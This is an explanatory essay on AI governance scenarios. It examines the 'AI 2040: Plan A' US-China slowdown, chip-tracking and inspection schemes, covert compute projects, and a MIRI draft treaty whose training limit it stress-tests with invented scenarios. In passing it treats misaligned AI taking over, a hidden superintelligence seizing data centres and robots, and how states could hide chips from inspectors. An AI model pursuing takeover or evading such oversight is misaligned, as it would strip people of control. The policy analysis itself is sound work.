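A reader of the October post objects that asking whether the world is in equilibrium assumes that governments act rationally. The reader doubts this of Trump, citing tariffs and incoherent export controls. If Xi insulted Trump on television, neither country's interests would change, but American policy might. The post allows for irrational behaviour as long as the author states the reason for it. To test an agreement, it would be sensible to write the scenario at least twice, once with calculating leaders and once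 with an angry one, and see whether the rules hold in both.

### Vivid stories, single paths and premature details

People tend to judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Readers can therefore overestimate the likelihood of a detailed scenario, since every added event makes the story more vivid but less likely. If a plot needs ten independent events that each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%.

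Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that unlikely things do happen, and that a scenario without any would be even less likely. That is a fair defence of including surprises, but readers need separate estimates to judge the odds. According to Friedman, individual Plan A authors gave it a 3–15% chance of happening, far less than its detail might suggest. Kokotajlo's figure rose from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's July breach.

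Authors can also mark which details matter, so that critics are less likely to spend time on the others. In Plan A, development resumes in January 2030, after the countries become confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights. According to the follow-up post, the date isn't essential, because the countries could have stayed paused for longer. The plan depends more on the countries eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible.

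A single story also follows only one path. With ten yes-or-no turning points there are 1,024 paths, and a rule that works on one may fail on most of the others. The AI Futures Project calls fixating on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method. It wants more scenarios for variants of Plan A with changed assumptions and for rival plans, such as an indefinite halt, limits on each country's stock of chips, or one international project with everyone else kept well behind. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo sees Plan A as a "floor" that any competing proposal should at least match. But until other groups write more scenarios, Plan A has an advantage it may not deserve, because a short proposal could be the better policy even if nobody has had time to write a 14-year scenario for it.

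Some supporters of a treaty think negotiators need a shared goal first and can settle the exact rules as they learn what each side will accept. The history of nuclear weapons supports this only in part. States built up their controls over decades, one treaty at a time. But in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to rid the world of nuclear weapons and still couldn't agree, because the Americans wanted international control in place before they gave up their bombs and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Negotiators can use a scenario to spot when the order of the steps will decide whether anyone signs, though they can't learn from it what the other side will accept. They would have to treat it as a draft, since a government attached to one version might reject a compromise that worked just as well.

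### Does scenario work improve decisions?

Nobody seems to have shown that writing scenarios improves AI policy. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios and regularly ask for them. That is evidence of demand, but the office gives no measure of whether the scenarios improved decisions. The AI Futures Project's best evidence is that writing its scenario clearly led it to add a verification programme to its own plan. The change looks like an improvement, but no government has tried either version of the plan.

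Researchers could test part of the claim with a small trial. They could plant known flaws in a draft agreement, have some experts write scenarios about it and others review it clause by clause, and count the flaws each group found in the same amount of time. The trial wouldn't show whether governments would act on such findings.

Kokotajlo's favourite military example illustrates the difference. In 1942, Japanese commanders played war games to test their plan for the Battle of Midway. In one, as Kokotajlo tells it, the player on the American side had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know about the attack. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle in much the same way. One famous case can't show how often such warnings are right, since people are less likely to remember games whose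 warnings proved wrong.

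## What rules does the AI 2040 scenario propose, and do they hold up?

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the fullest attempt so far to work out an AI agreement as a story. In it, American companies were on course to build superintelligence by about 2030, and a deal between the United States and China delays it to 2040. The launch post, *AI 2040*, presents this as a recommendation and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, goes through the 90-page text chapter by chapter. These are the main events:

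| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal, China accepts, and all new training stops |
| 2030 | Training resumes under shared rules |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% in one year |
| 2034 | The world's AI compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries pause |
| 2040 | A careful advance to superintelligence begins |

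### Why would China and the United States sign?

The story assumes wise choices only from the United States, so the team needed plausible reasons for China to accept an agreement. In the 2029 chapter, Chinese leaders worry about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and they fear what the United States might do once it has superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

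Those are good reasons for China as a country. In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, a commenter pointed out that they are not obviously good reasons for Xi and his inner circle, who would govern much richer citizens but have less power over them. Another participant replied that the leaders' alternative is to lose the race, and possibly be removed or killed. That argument works only if the leaders believe that superintelligence is close and that the Americans would build it first.

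Washington may be harder to persuade than Beijing, but the scenario avoids this problem by assuming that Washington chooses wisely. Under Plan A, China gets access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that the concessions needed to attract Beijing are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Trump's refusal in September to integrate the two countries' AI efforts suggests that Friedman is right, at least about the current president.

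The deal's date is also a problem. In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, about a year before AI can automate coding at the leading companies in early 2030. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, considered 2030 the middle of the plausible range. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expects faster progress. In late July 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that he puts even odds on AI fully automating its own research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a 2029 deal has about a one in two chance of coming too late for the plan as written.

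The team has partly answered this by changing the order. In August it suggested starting with rules for American companies and expanding them into an international deal later. Hamamoto lists four options:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally.
- They reserve a minimum share of compute for outside customers (say 70%) and for safety research that others can see (say 25%).
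- They automate AI research only with models below a set level of capability, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk.

Kokotajlo argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which build on American progress. A willing government could adopt all of these rules without other countries' agreement, long before inspections of Chinese data centres began.

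### Finding the old chips and following the new ones

One of the scenario's other branches, Plan C, shows why Plan A starts with inspections. In Plan C, the US president looks for a deal and China insists on checking American compliance, but the United States refuses to admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American company pauses anyway, then resumes after its competitors catch up.

In Plan A the two countries do admit each other's inspectors. The first steps are crude because they have to work before better equipment exists:

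1. Data-centre owners, chip factories and other suppliers publish their large purchases and sales. The first declarations cover companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of about $100 million.
2. Analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side's inspectors visit the other's sites.
3. All new training stops, although companies keep serving customers with existing models. Meanwhile both sides fit each other's data centres with devices that can confirm nobody is training. Alexander expects this technology to take one to two years to develop.
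4. Within a year, governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

In the scenario, about 1% of chip sales can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because the chips are out of use. Analysts find half of these chips by spotting data centres on satellite images. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty. The amnesty probably matters more than it seems, because satellite images don't reliably reveal data centres with fewer than about 10,000 chips, and people who know about those need a reason to come forward.

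Even after a perfect search, either country could build up a new secret stock of chips, so the two countries control new chips jointly. Factories sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries make sure that the chips reach monitored data centres. Alexander calls this part easy because so few companies can design or make AI chips.

Tracking chips gets harder as production grows. The 0.001% threshold implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029, compared with 60 billion in 2034. If only one in 10,000 chips were unaccounted for in 2034, that would be 6 million H100-equivalents, more than 2% of the world total when the deal began. Tracking 98.5% of chips may be good enough in 2029, but it would be far too little in 2034. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author, acknowledges in a footnote that inspectors must account for an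 ever larger percentage of chips to rule out a hidden project of a given size.

### Open research and private chats

Plan A has two kinds of data centre. One kind only serves customers, and the connections between its chips are so slow that training on them would be extremely inefficient. The other kind is for research and training, and the work done there is published. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' chats would be no less private than today, but critics of the plan's monitoring dispute this.

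The team worries that a small regulatory agency may lack expertise, give in to the companies or punish the ones it dislikes, so the publishing rule is meant to let outsiders check the agency's work. Kokotajlo cites OpenAI's July breach, when outsiders had to wait for the company to release details bit by bit.

Unfortunately, hidden projects could also read what the companies publish. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates the trade-off for three policies:

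| Policy | Share of AI progress that leaks to covert projects | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The first figure assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and that 67% of that half leaks. It assumes the other half comes from training compute, and that 10% of it leaks through stolen weights. (The post labels the 67% as the share "defended", but its totals add up only if that share leaks.) These numbers are one person's guesses, but they show that the team knowingly accepts a large leak in exchange for better oversight.

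The team tries to limit the damage by having AI improve mainly through bigger training runs instead of better methods, because governments can guard or switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked method. Extra compute can also make up for the efficiency lost to safety measures, a loss the post calls a safety tax. For example, governments could ban models that reason in strings of numbers that humans can't read, and companies could compensate by using more chips.

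Openness also weakens the profit motive for safety research, because competitors could copy the results for free. The post suggests large public subsidies, or temporary patents that would let a company with a new safety technique deploy more capable models. The patents would reward safety work with faster progress, so regulators would have to be confident that the technique worked.

### A ceiling that rises in step

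In AI 2040, companies in many countries train better models from 2030 under a capability ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, so that neither gains an advantage over the other.

An equal ceiling on models isn't enough, because a country with more machines also grows faster. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start, and the United States could easily crush China. The countries therefore limit robots as well as chips, and confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them monitor. The United States gets 35% of the compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%.

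The United States has received about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, and China about 10%. The deal would halve the American share and double the Chinese share, though both countries would have far more compute than today.

In 2035 the countries pause, at the point where AI matches top human experts in every field. The team chose that level because it thinks people could contain such systems even if some were misaligned, but could not contain a superintelligence. The team also wants capable AI to do most of the work on alignment, so it didn't choose a lower level. One of the scenario's supplements estimates that Plan A would produce the equivalent of a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 researcher-years in an all-out race. If expert-level AI turned out to be too dangerous, the countries would have to pause earlier, and the AI doing the alignment work would be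 less capable.

By 2040 in the story, regulators trust the AI systems enough to loosen the limits. Human governments still make everyday policy, but AI gets the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that no leader can use them to start a war or stage a coup. This rule exists because the deal is fragile as long as people can break it.

The year 2040 matters less than the title suggests. Alexander says that superintelligence follows the handover so quickly "just for narrative flow", and that trustworthy AI systems could take until 2100 if they needed to. According to 80,000 Hours, the pause before the handover can also last until alignment is solved. But a longer pause is risky, because governments may abandon the deal and any hidden project continues.

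### How many chips could stay hidden?

Published accounts of the plan give several figures for hidden chips, and they measure different things:

- *Introducing Plan A* says that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5%.
- In the scenario's main text, each side is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.
- The supplement on covert projects estimates what a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the deal and left no unambiguous evidence. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, and its median is roughly 0.5%.

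The team's best guess for a Chinese project is about 0.5%. Alexander's 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end, which makes sense because Alexander assumes that China hides as much as it can. But Alexander applies the percentage both to all existing chips and to China's own. If China owns a tenth of the world's compute, 1.5% of the world total would be 15% of China's compute, ten times as much as 1.5% of China's own.

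Smuggling data provide a rough check on the team's 1.5% estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about 4% of the world's stock at the time. Although that is well above 1.5%, the two figures are compatible because many owners of smuggled chips might declare them in return for an amnesty, and the same 660,000 would be only about 0.2% of the stock in the scenario's 2029. The team's estimate therefore depends on legal production growing much faster than smuggling.

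A small hidden share still sets a time limit, because the hidden project keeps going while everyone else holds back. Without a deal, the scenario's leading company would need about two years from the start of 2029 to reach superintelligence. Suppose it would have used a tenth of the world's compute, which was OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. Suppose also that each tenfold cut in compute makes progress either three times slower, as Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare, or six times slower, as the team's research estimates. A hidden project would then need roughly this long:

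| Hidden share of world compute | Three times slower per tenfold cut | Six times slower per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 years | 72 years |
| 0.5% | 8 years | 21 years |
| 1.5% | 5 years | 9 years |

This calculation leaves out chips wearing out, which would slow the project, and published research, which would help it. The team's own calculation is more reassuring, and according to Alexander it gives a project with the missing 1.5% more than a decade. Either way, the deal has to achieve its purpose within about ten years, and the team can't be sure of having even that long. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is about to, at around 20%.

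### The team's own odds

That co-author thinks the bigger risk is that the deal itself fails. Another member of the team estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the two risks were independent, the deal would have a 40% chance of lasting ten years without either problem.

A supplement by co-author Eli Lifland compares Plan A with the alternatives that don't involve a deal with China. Hamamoto reports the figures in the table. The first two columns of numbers are Lifland's medians for what happens if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely the plan is to happen.

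| Plan | What the United States does | AI doesn't take over | Great future | Chance of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its companies through domestic rules | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
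| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Every author who gave estimates thought the race was the most likely path.

Other accounts give different odds for Plan A, partly because they came later. In late July, 80,000 Hours reported 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", which is a broader category. On 3 August, Lawfare's host said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. In late October, Hamamoto repeated the original 3–15% for Plan A, which excludes Kokotajlo's newer figure. All these estimates predate the September summit at which the United States and China agreed to start an AI dialogue.

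Estimates of the chance of failure also vary. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compared to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Lifland's 72% implies a 28% chance that misaligned AI takes over. Kokotajlo may be estimating the chance of a narrower outcome, or he may be more optimistic about the plan.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future, but only if the plan lasts ten years and goes well. Lifland's 42% covers attempts in general, including those that collapse or go badly. The post also gives 50% for a ten-year slowdown that simply caps compute, and 20% for no slowdown. Much of the benefit the team hopes for therefore depends on regulators making good decisions during the slowdown, and delay alone would achieve less.

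### What all the new chips do to a collapse

Tom Davidson of Forethought raises the "dry tinder" objection that if Plan A collapsed, the chips built up under it would make the race that followed much faster. Kokotajlo guesses that extra compute would speed up progress less than Davidson expects, but even by Kokotajlo's guess, a hundredfold increase in compute would shrink a year of progress to about six weeks.

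*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that the extra compute could easily lead to "more risk than if no slowdown had happened at all". Its answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which the countries wreck the new data centres if the deal fails. The scenario therefore puts the American data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and the Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. According to the post, if the sites were far from the rival, their owner might try to defend them, or the rival might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. With the sites next to the rival, the owner can't hold them and would rather destroy its own chips than let an enemy take them.

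Each country would keep a smaller agreed reserve, in proportion to the balance before the deal. Over time, the reserves could also include chips with a relatively safe model built permanently into the hardware. If the deal collapsed, these chips would keep some of AI's benefits available without giving anyone much help in a race.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without this fail-safe but would be riskier. That seems too relaxed, given the team's own estimate that a deal has a 50% chance of failing or degrading within ten years. At those odds, the countries would quite likely need the fail-safe, and it would have to work the first time. If the deal collapsed in the mid-2030s without it, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed.

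### Who decides what is safe?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half of a deal because it has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying compute but almost none for how governments would agree on what to allow. The paper also criticises the plan's lack of a procedure for disputes.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* presents this as a strength. Because research is open, countries can see how the others regulate and can negotiate until their rules match. No global regulator has to make decisions based on secrets that it can't share. That could work for a rule that both sides want. When they disagree, each government can see what the other allows, but openness doesn't give them a way to decide which rule to adopt, and the plan needs such decisions every time the ceiling rises.

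The policy commentator Séb Krier raised other doubts, which Hamamoto summarises. Krier thinks that telling a plan as a story can make it seem more consistent than it is, that giving governments more power for the sake of transparency is risky, and that the team paid too little attention to Taiwan and the deal with China. On 14 July the team replied that the plan would spread power, leave AI companies in private hands and let governments learn by trying. The team also said that the US government already has strong powers over these companies, and that transparency would let the public see how officials use them.

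A commenter on the launch post doubts that the companies would stay private, because a government would have no reason to make the deal unless it believed in superintelligence, and a government that believed in it would be unlikely to leave it to private companies. The American government has so far tried to influence AI companies without owning them, but it has not faced a situation like the one the scenario describes in 2029.

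The economic forecasts have also drawn criticism. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts there is a realistic path to 50% growth in one year "that isn't really science fantasy". Kokotajlo argues that once machines can do nearly all jobs and factories can double the number of machines every year, the economy can double every year too. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan, predicts that the real future will be less relatable than the one in the story.

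If the economy grew at an ordinary pace, the rules about chips would work just as well, and limits on growth would matter less. But the plan would lose one of its main attractions. The team expects people to tolerate restraint because even slowed-down AI makes everyone rich. Without that wealth, voters and companies would have less patience with a decade of limits.

### A longer shutdown

The team thinks a rival plan, Plan S (for "shut it all down"), may be better than its own. In this plan, a new president seeks a global moratorium and China agrees. Existing models keep running, and because chips are no longer used for training, customers can use about twice as much AI as before. Governments ban research into better algorithms. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI compute and every advanced chip factory. Covert projects appear, but AI research becomes as taboo as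 human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before. The plan broadly matches the agreement that MIRI drafted.

Plan S is simpler than Plan A, so inexpert regulators are less likely to ruin it. They would mostly have to keep saying no, whereas under Plan A they would have to judge each new model. The team still prefers Plan A because it expects the shutdown under Plan S to collapse within about a decade. By then, researchers would have learned less about alignment than under Plan A, because they would have had only weaker models to study and to help them.

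If the 50% risk of failure in ten years stayed constant, an agreement would have a 75% chance of failing within 20 years and an 88% chance within 30. Those odds are bad for a halt meant to last decades, but the risk could fall as people got used to the ban, or rise as the original fear faded.

A failed shutdown would probably also do less damage than a failed Plan A. If Plan S failed, the world would resume racing with roughly the chips it had before, plus whatever factories had made since. If Plan A failed, the world would have more safety research but perhaps a hundred times the compute, unless the countries destroyed it. Someone who doubts the countries would do that should find Plan S more attractive than the team does.

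A commenter in the launch discussion proposed making a shutdown harder to reverse. Governments would destroy many AI chips, the chip factories, the lithography machines and the equipment that makes those machines, and would split up the teams that know how to use them. If the deal then failed, the commenter expected countries to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate again.

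One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage when the world has billions of them, but if the world had hardly any, the same project might improve its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred by 2040 and be a few years from automating AI research.

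The commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that a government willing to blow up its own chip factories would probably be too afraid of AI to run a secret project. The commenter added that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, that spies would probably find the site, and that a hidden superintelligence could do more harm in Plan A's world, where it could take over existing data centres and robots. These are good arguments about the two governments that would start the ban, but they are weaker for governments 15 years later, which might have forgotten why their predecessors were afraid.

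### Fewer chips instead of slower research

A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, proposed a less drastic variant called "Plan A*". It keeps much of Plan A but limits the supply of chips instead of trying to stop better algorithms. The staff member thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the scenario's authors listed it among about five plans that are competitive with Plan A.

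The variant avoids two of Plan A's biggest difficulties. Much less dry tinder would build up, and officials could count chips and factories, which is far easier than judging what research is too dangerous. But the variant would also make the economic boom smaller, so governments would have less to share out.

Its weakness is that better algorithms can reach hidden projects. If the shortage of chips slowed progress until the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, a model like Grok 4 would need about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train after 15 years. Sixteen H100s, which would fit in an office, could do that in 11 days. After 30 years, one H100 could do it in about eight minutes.

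Those figures hold only if the gains carry over to small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of past progress came from methods that help most at large scale, so the real decline could be much slower. In that case, limiting chips could provide the time promised in the Lightcone proposal. Otherwise, governments would eventually need to limit research too, and would face the hard judgments about algorithms that the variant was meant to avoid.

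## What happens to one training limit in three scenarios?

Suppose an international agreement had only one rule, which banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Both figures are in Article II of the MIRI draft, which has fourteen other articles to support them. Leaving those articles out shows which ones the two limits depend on. The scenarios below were invented for this reference and aren't forecasts, and nobody has proposed the rule in this form.

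### How long a run takes

If an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in training, sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second. At that rate, they need about 156 million seconds, or about five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes |

Scher and colleagues assume faster arithmetic and get two years for 16 chips. The scenarios below use the slower figure, which favors the rule, so any failure would come sooner on their numbers.

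The two halves of the rule seem to fit together well. Anyone may keep 16 chips in an office, but many of those chips would wear out before they finished a banned training run. Splitting a larger stock into small groups doesn't get around the rule either, because the draft counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same job.

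### A government hides its chips

The rule takes effect in 2029, after one government has spent the previous year moving 1.5 million H100-equivalents into undeclared buildings. That number is the median estimate for a Chinese covert project in *AI 2040*, according to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*. One of the scenario's authors adds there that the estimate doesn't yet account for detection.

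Inspectors visit the declared data centres and find no run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The hidden chips could in theory finish a run of that size every 28 minutes. The government would be unlikely to put them all in one place, where they would draw about 1,500 megawatts. It might instead use 150 buildings with 10,000 chips each, around the size at which satellites can no longer reliably detect a data centre. Each building could complete a banned run in three days without exchanging data with the others, so together they could complete about 19,000 a year.

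The cap on training runs hasn't helped at all here, because inspectors can enforce it only on chips they know about. Everything depends on the search. If no hidden group is to finish a banned run within a year, the largest one that inspectors may miss has 79 chips:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 79

Inspectors who located 99.9% of the 280 million H100-equivalents in Plan A's 2029 would still miss 280,000.

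Scher and colleagues argue that tracking new production would not be enough, even if factories make so many new chips that the old ones soon become a small share of the total, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Under a fixed cap they are right, since 80 chips can break it however many others exist. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because each government would assume that the other had not declared all its chips.

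An appendix to their draft gives a timetable for the search, starting with the largest groups. The last column applies the 40% assumption to the smallest group in each row.

| Size of group | Found by | Time the smallest would need for a banned run |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 3 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 29 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 9.5 months |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | Almost 5 years |

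The deadlines look well chosen except for the largest group in each row. A cluster of 9,900 chips doesn't have to be on the register until day 10, by which time it could have finished three banned runs. The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which sets a 120-day deadline for the whole task. A drafter could fix both problems by requiring owners to keep a group switched off until inspectors have counted it.

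That wouldn't stop a government that is hiding the chips. Many of the proposed search methods assume that the local authorities want to find them. For example, police could pose as black-market dealers, or the state could buy up chips, including broken ones that someone might repair. If the government is hostile, the appendix gives sting operations no value and relies more on sales records, power data and whistleblowers. Inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters draw as much power as a large data centre and a data centre could be disguised as one.

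In this story the hiding took place in the year before the rule began, so the count of chips has to start before the cap does. Countries could exchange several years of sales records while they were still negotiating. If a chip appeared in the records but nobody could produce it, the country of its last known owner could be allowed to buy one fewer new chip. This would be unfair to a country that had lost chips to smugglers, but it would give that country a strong reason to look for them.

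### Training gets cheaper

Now suppose the search worked and no hidden group has more than 16 chips, but improving training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. That rate is illustrative, since published estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold.

| Years after the start | Compute that matches an original 10²⁴ FLOP run | Time on 16 chips | Group that would still need 5 years |
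|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 months | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 0.6 of a chip |

In year three, a start-up uses 16 chips to train a model in 67 days. Training an equally capable model when the rule began would have required a banned run. The start-up has hidden nothing and broken no law, and anyone else with half a million dollars' worth of hardware can do the same. The limits have to fall, but the bare rule doesn't let anyone lower them.

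In the MIRI draft, the power to change the limits comes from Article III. The technical body proposes changes using evidence from tests, which Article XIII allows it to run on models that developers have trained within the limits. In urgent cases, its head, the Director-General, can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

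Suppose the Director-General cuts the training limit to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. One of the two governments refuses to approve the cut because it suspects that the other wants to hold back its universities, so the old limit returns on day 31. The harm comes from returning to the looser limit rather than from the thirty days, since the compute needed to train a given model falls by only about 9% in a month at this rate. The review conference doesn't help much, because it meets every three years and the compute needed falls by a factor of 27 between meetings.

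A safer rule would reverse the default and keep a lowered limit in force until both governments agree to raise it. The agreement could also automatically cut the limit each year to a third of its previous level, unless both governments accept evidence that progress has been slower. Governments may dislike giving an official this much power, but they could restrict emergency cuts to a factor of ten, say, and require the official to publish the reasons.

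Lowering the limit works much better for training runs than for groups of chips. Scher and colleagues mention possibly halving the limit on groups to eight H100-equivalents, but that would offset only seven and a half months of progress. After two and a half years, one chip can do what 16 did at the start. The draft has no plan for finding single chips, and its timetable gives the date for registering them as "Never". Scher and colleagues considered a register of every chip and every sale but left it out, partly because they expect few other chips to remain once the larger groups are registered.

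In this scenario those few are the ones that matter, and by year three it is late to start looking for them. It would be much easier to register every AI chip from the beginning, even if its owner may keep it at home and use it freely. Registration alone wouldn't prevent misuse, but inspectors would know where to go if the limit on groups had to be lowered.

A register of AI chips can't remain effective forever if training keeps needing less compute. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and one or two more years of progress at this rate would make up that difference. The remaining option is to slow the progress. If limits on research held the gain to 1.3-fold a year, 16 chips in year three would still need more than two years to match an original 10²⁴ FLOP run. So the rule needs either research restrictions like those in the draft's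 Article VIII or an end date.

### A new government gives notice

In the last scenario, every chip is on the register and research has slowed. In year four, a new government takes office in one of the two leading countries. It announces that the country will leave with twelve months' notice, as the agreement allows. The country has 5 million H100-equivalents in declared data centres, where they serve existing models to customers. For now, the scenario leaves out the draft's terms about what happens to those chips.

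On the first day, the limits still apply and the inspectors stay. But everyone can work out that once the notice period ends, the 5 million chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight minutes and repeat Grok 4's training in three days.

During the first month, the departing country's companies hire researchers, collect data and rehearse with small training runs, all of which the bare rule permits. In the second month, its rival notices. The rival can't be sure the departing country will wait the full year, so it makes the same preparations and considers giving notice too. By the third month, the departing government is keeping inspectors out of some buildings, citing security. Both countries are now preparing to race as soon as the notice period ends.

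The notice period is useful only if, when it ends, the departing country can't finish a dangerous run before the others can respond. If a response takes R seconds, the run needs F operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the country may keep at most F ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × R) chips. If the others need six months to respond, the limit is about 160 chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if they worry only about a run the size of Grok 4's, the limit is 80,000 chips, less than 2% of what the country has.

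Removing most of the chips doesn't help much, because training time is inversely proportional to the number left. With 90% of them gone, a training run like Grok 4's takes 29 days instead of three, and with 99% gone it takes about nine and a half months. If trucks removed the chips at a steady rate over the year, the other parties would be in danger for nearly all of it. All the chips therefore have to be disabled at the start, and trucks can remove them later.

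The draft's Article XV goes part of the way. A departing state has to give up its chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines within the twelve months, or make them permanently unusable. Two gaps show up when one follows the months:

- The article has no intermediate deadlines, so a government could still have every chip in month eleven and claim to be on schedule.
- Chips that leave the country must go to a custodian the Executive Council approves. The council decides by consensus, and a departing United States or China would keep its seat until the notice ran out. It could reject every custodian, which would leave destruction as the only way to comply, and then delay that.

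Fixed dates would close the first gap, and a member that gives notice could lose its vote on custody. Neither change would help much if the departing country's own soldiers guard the data centres, so a way to switch off the chips has to be in place before anyone gives notice. Scher and colleagues list three options: chips that need regular approval, data centres in third countries, and a switch that lets each side permanently shut off the other's chips. Plan A also uses the first two.

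Regular approval has an advantage over a switch, because the chips stop if the other side does nothing. The approval would have to expire quickly, though, because 5 million chips can do 170 times the banned amount of training in a single day. Inspectors would also need to keep the connections between the chips slow in normal times, so that nobody could use the chips for a large training run without rewiring the building.

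Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. The draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable state that fears getting caught, and expresses the hope that fitting them to existing chips would take another one to two years. A government that gave notice before then could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. Of the three options, only placing new chips in third countries doesn't depend on new technology in the early years.

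These terms are hard on a government with a good reason to leave, such as a dangerous project in a country outside the agreement. The government would have to shut down its data centres just when it most wanted them. It would probably do better to stay and ask the other members to raise the limit for everyone.

### The rule, rewritten

| Revised rule | What forced the change |
|---|---|
| Before the limits begin, countries exchange sales records and register every AI chip. Missing chips count against a country's future purchases. | The government that hid chips did so before the rule began. Single chips became important once training got cheaper. |
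| No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and no group of more than 16 H100-equivalents may operate outside a monitored facility. Larger groups stay off until inspectors have counted them. | The original limits stand, but undeclared clusters could break them within days. |
| Both limits fall threefold a year, down to one chip for groups, unless both governments accept evidence of slower progress. The Director-General can cut them faster, and only both governments together can raise them. | After three years of cheaper training, 16 legal chips could match a banned run in 67 days, and one government could block a lower limit. |
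| Countries restrict research that makes training much cheaper. | A limit on groups can't usefully fall below one chip. |
| Monitored chips have slow connections and, once the technology exists, need daily approval from both governments. Until then, new chips go to third countries. | A departing government could use its data centres before anyone responded. |
| A member gives twelve months' notice, switches off its data centres that day, loses its vote on custody, and hands over its chips and chipmaking machines by fixed dates. | Notice alone started a race, and a departing member could veto the custodian. |

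The revised rule restores most of what the bare rule left out, which is a point in favour of the MIRI draft's length. It differs from the draft mainly in its register of individual chips, the lower limit that stays in force through a deadlock, and the switch-off on the day of notice. It also has a new weakness, because either government could shut down the other's AI services by withholding its daily approval during an unrelated quarrel.

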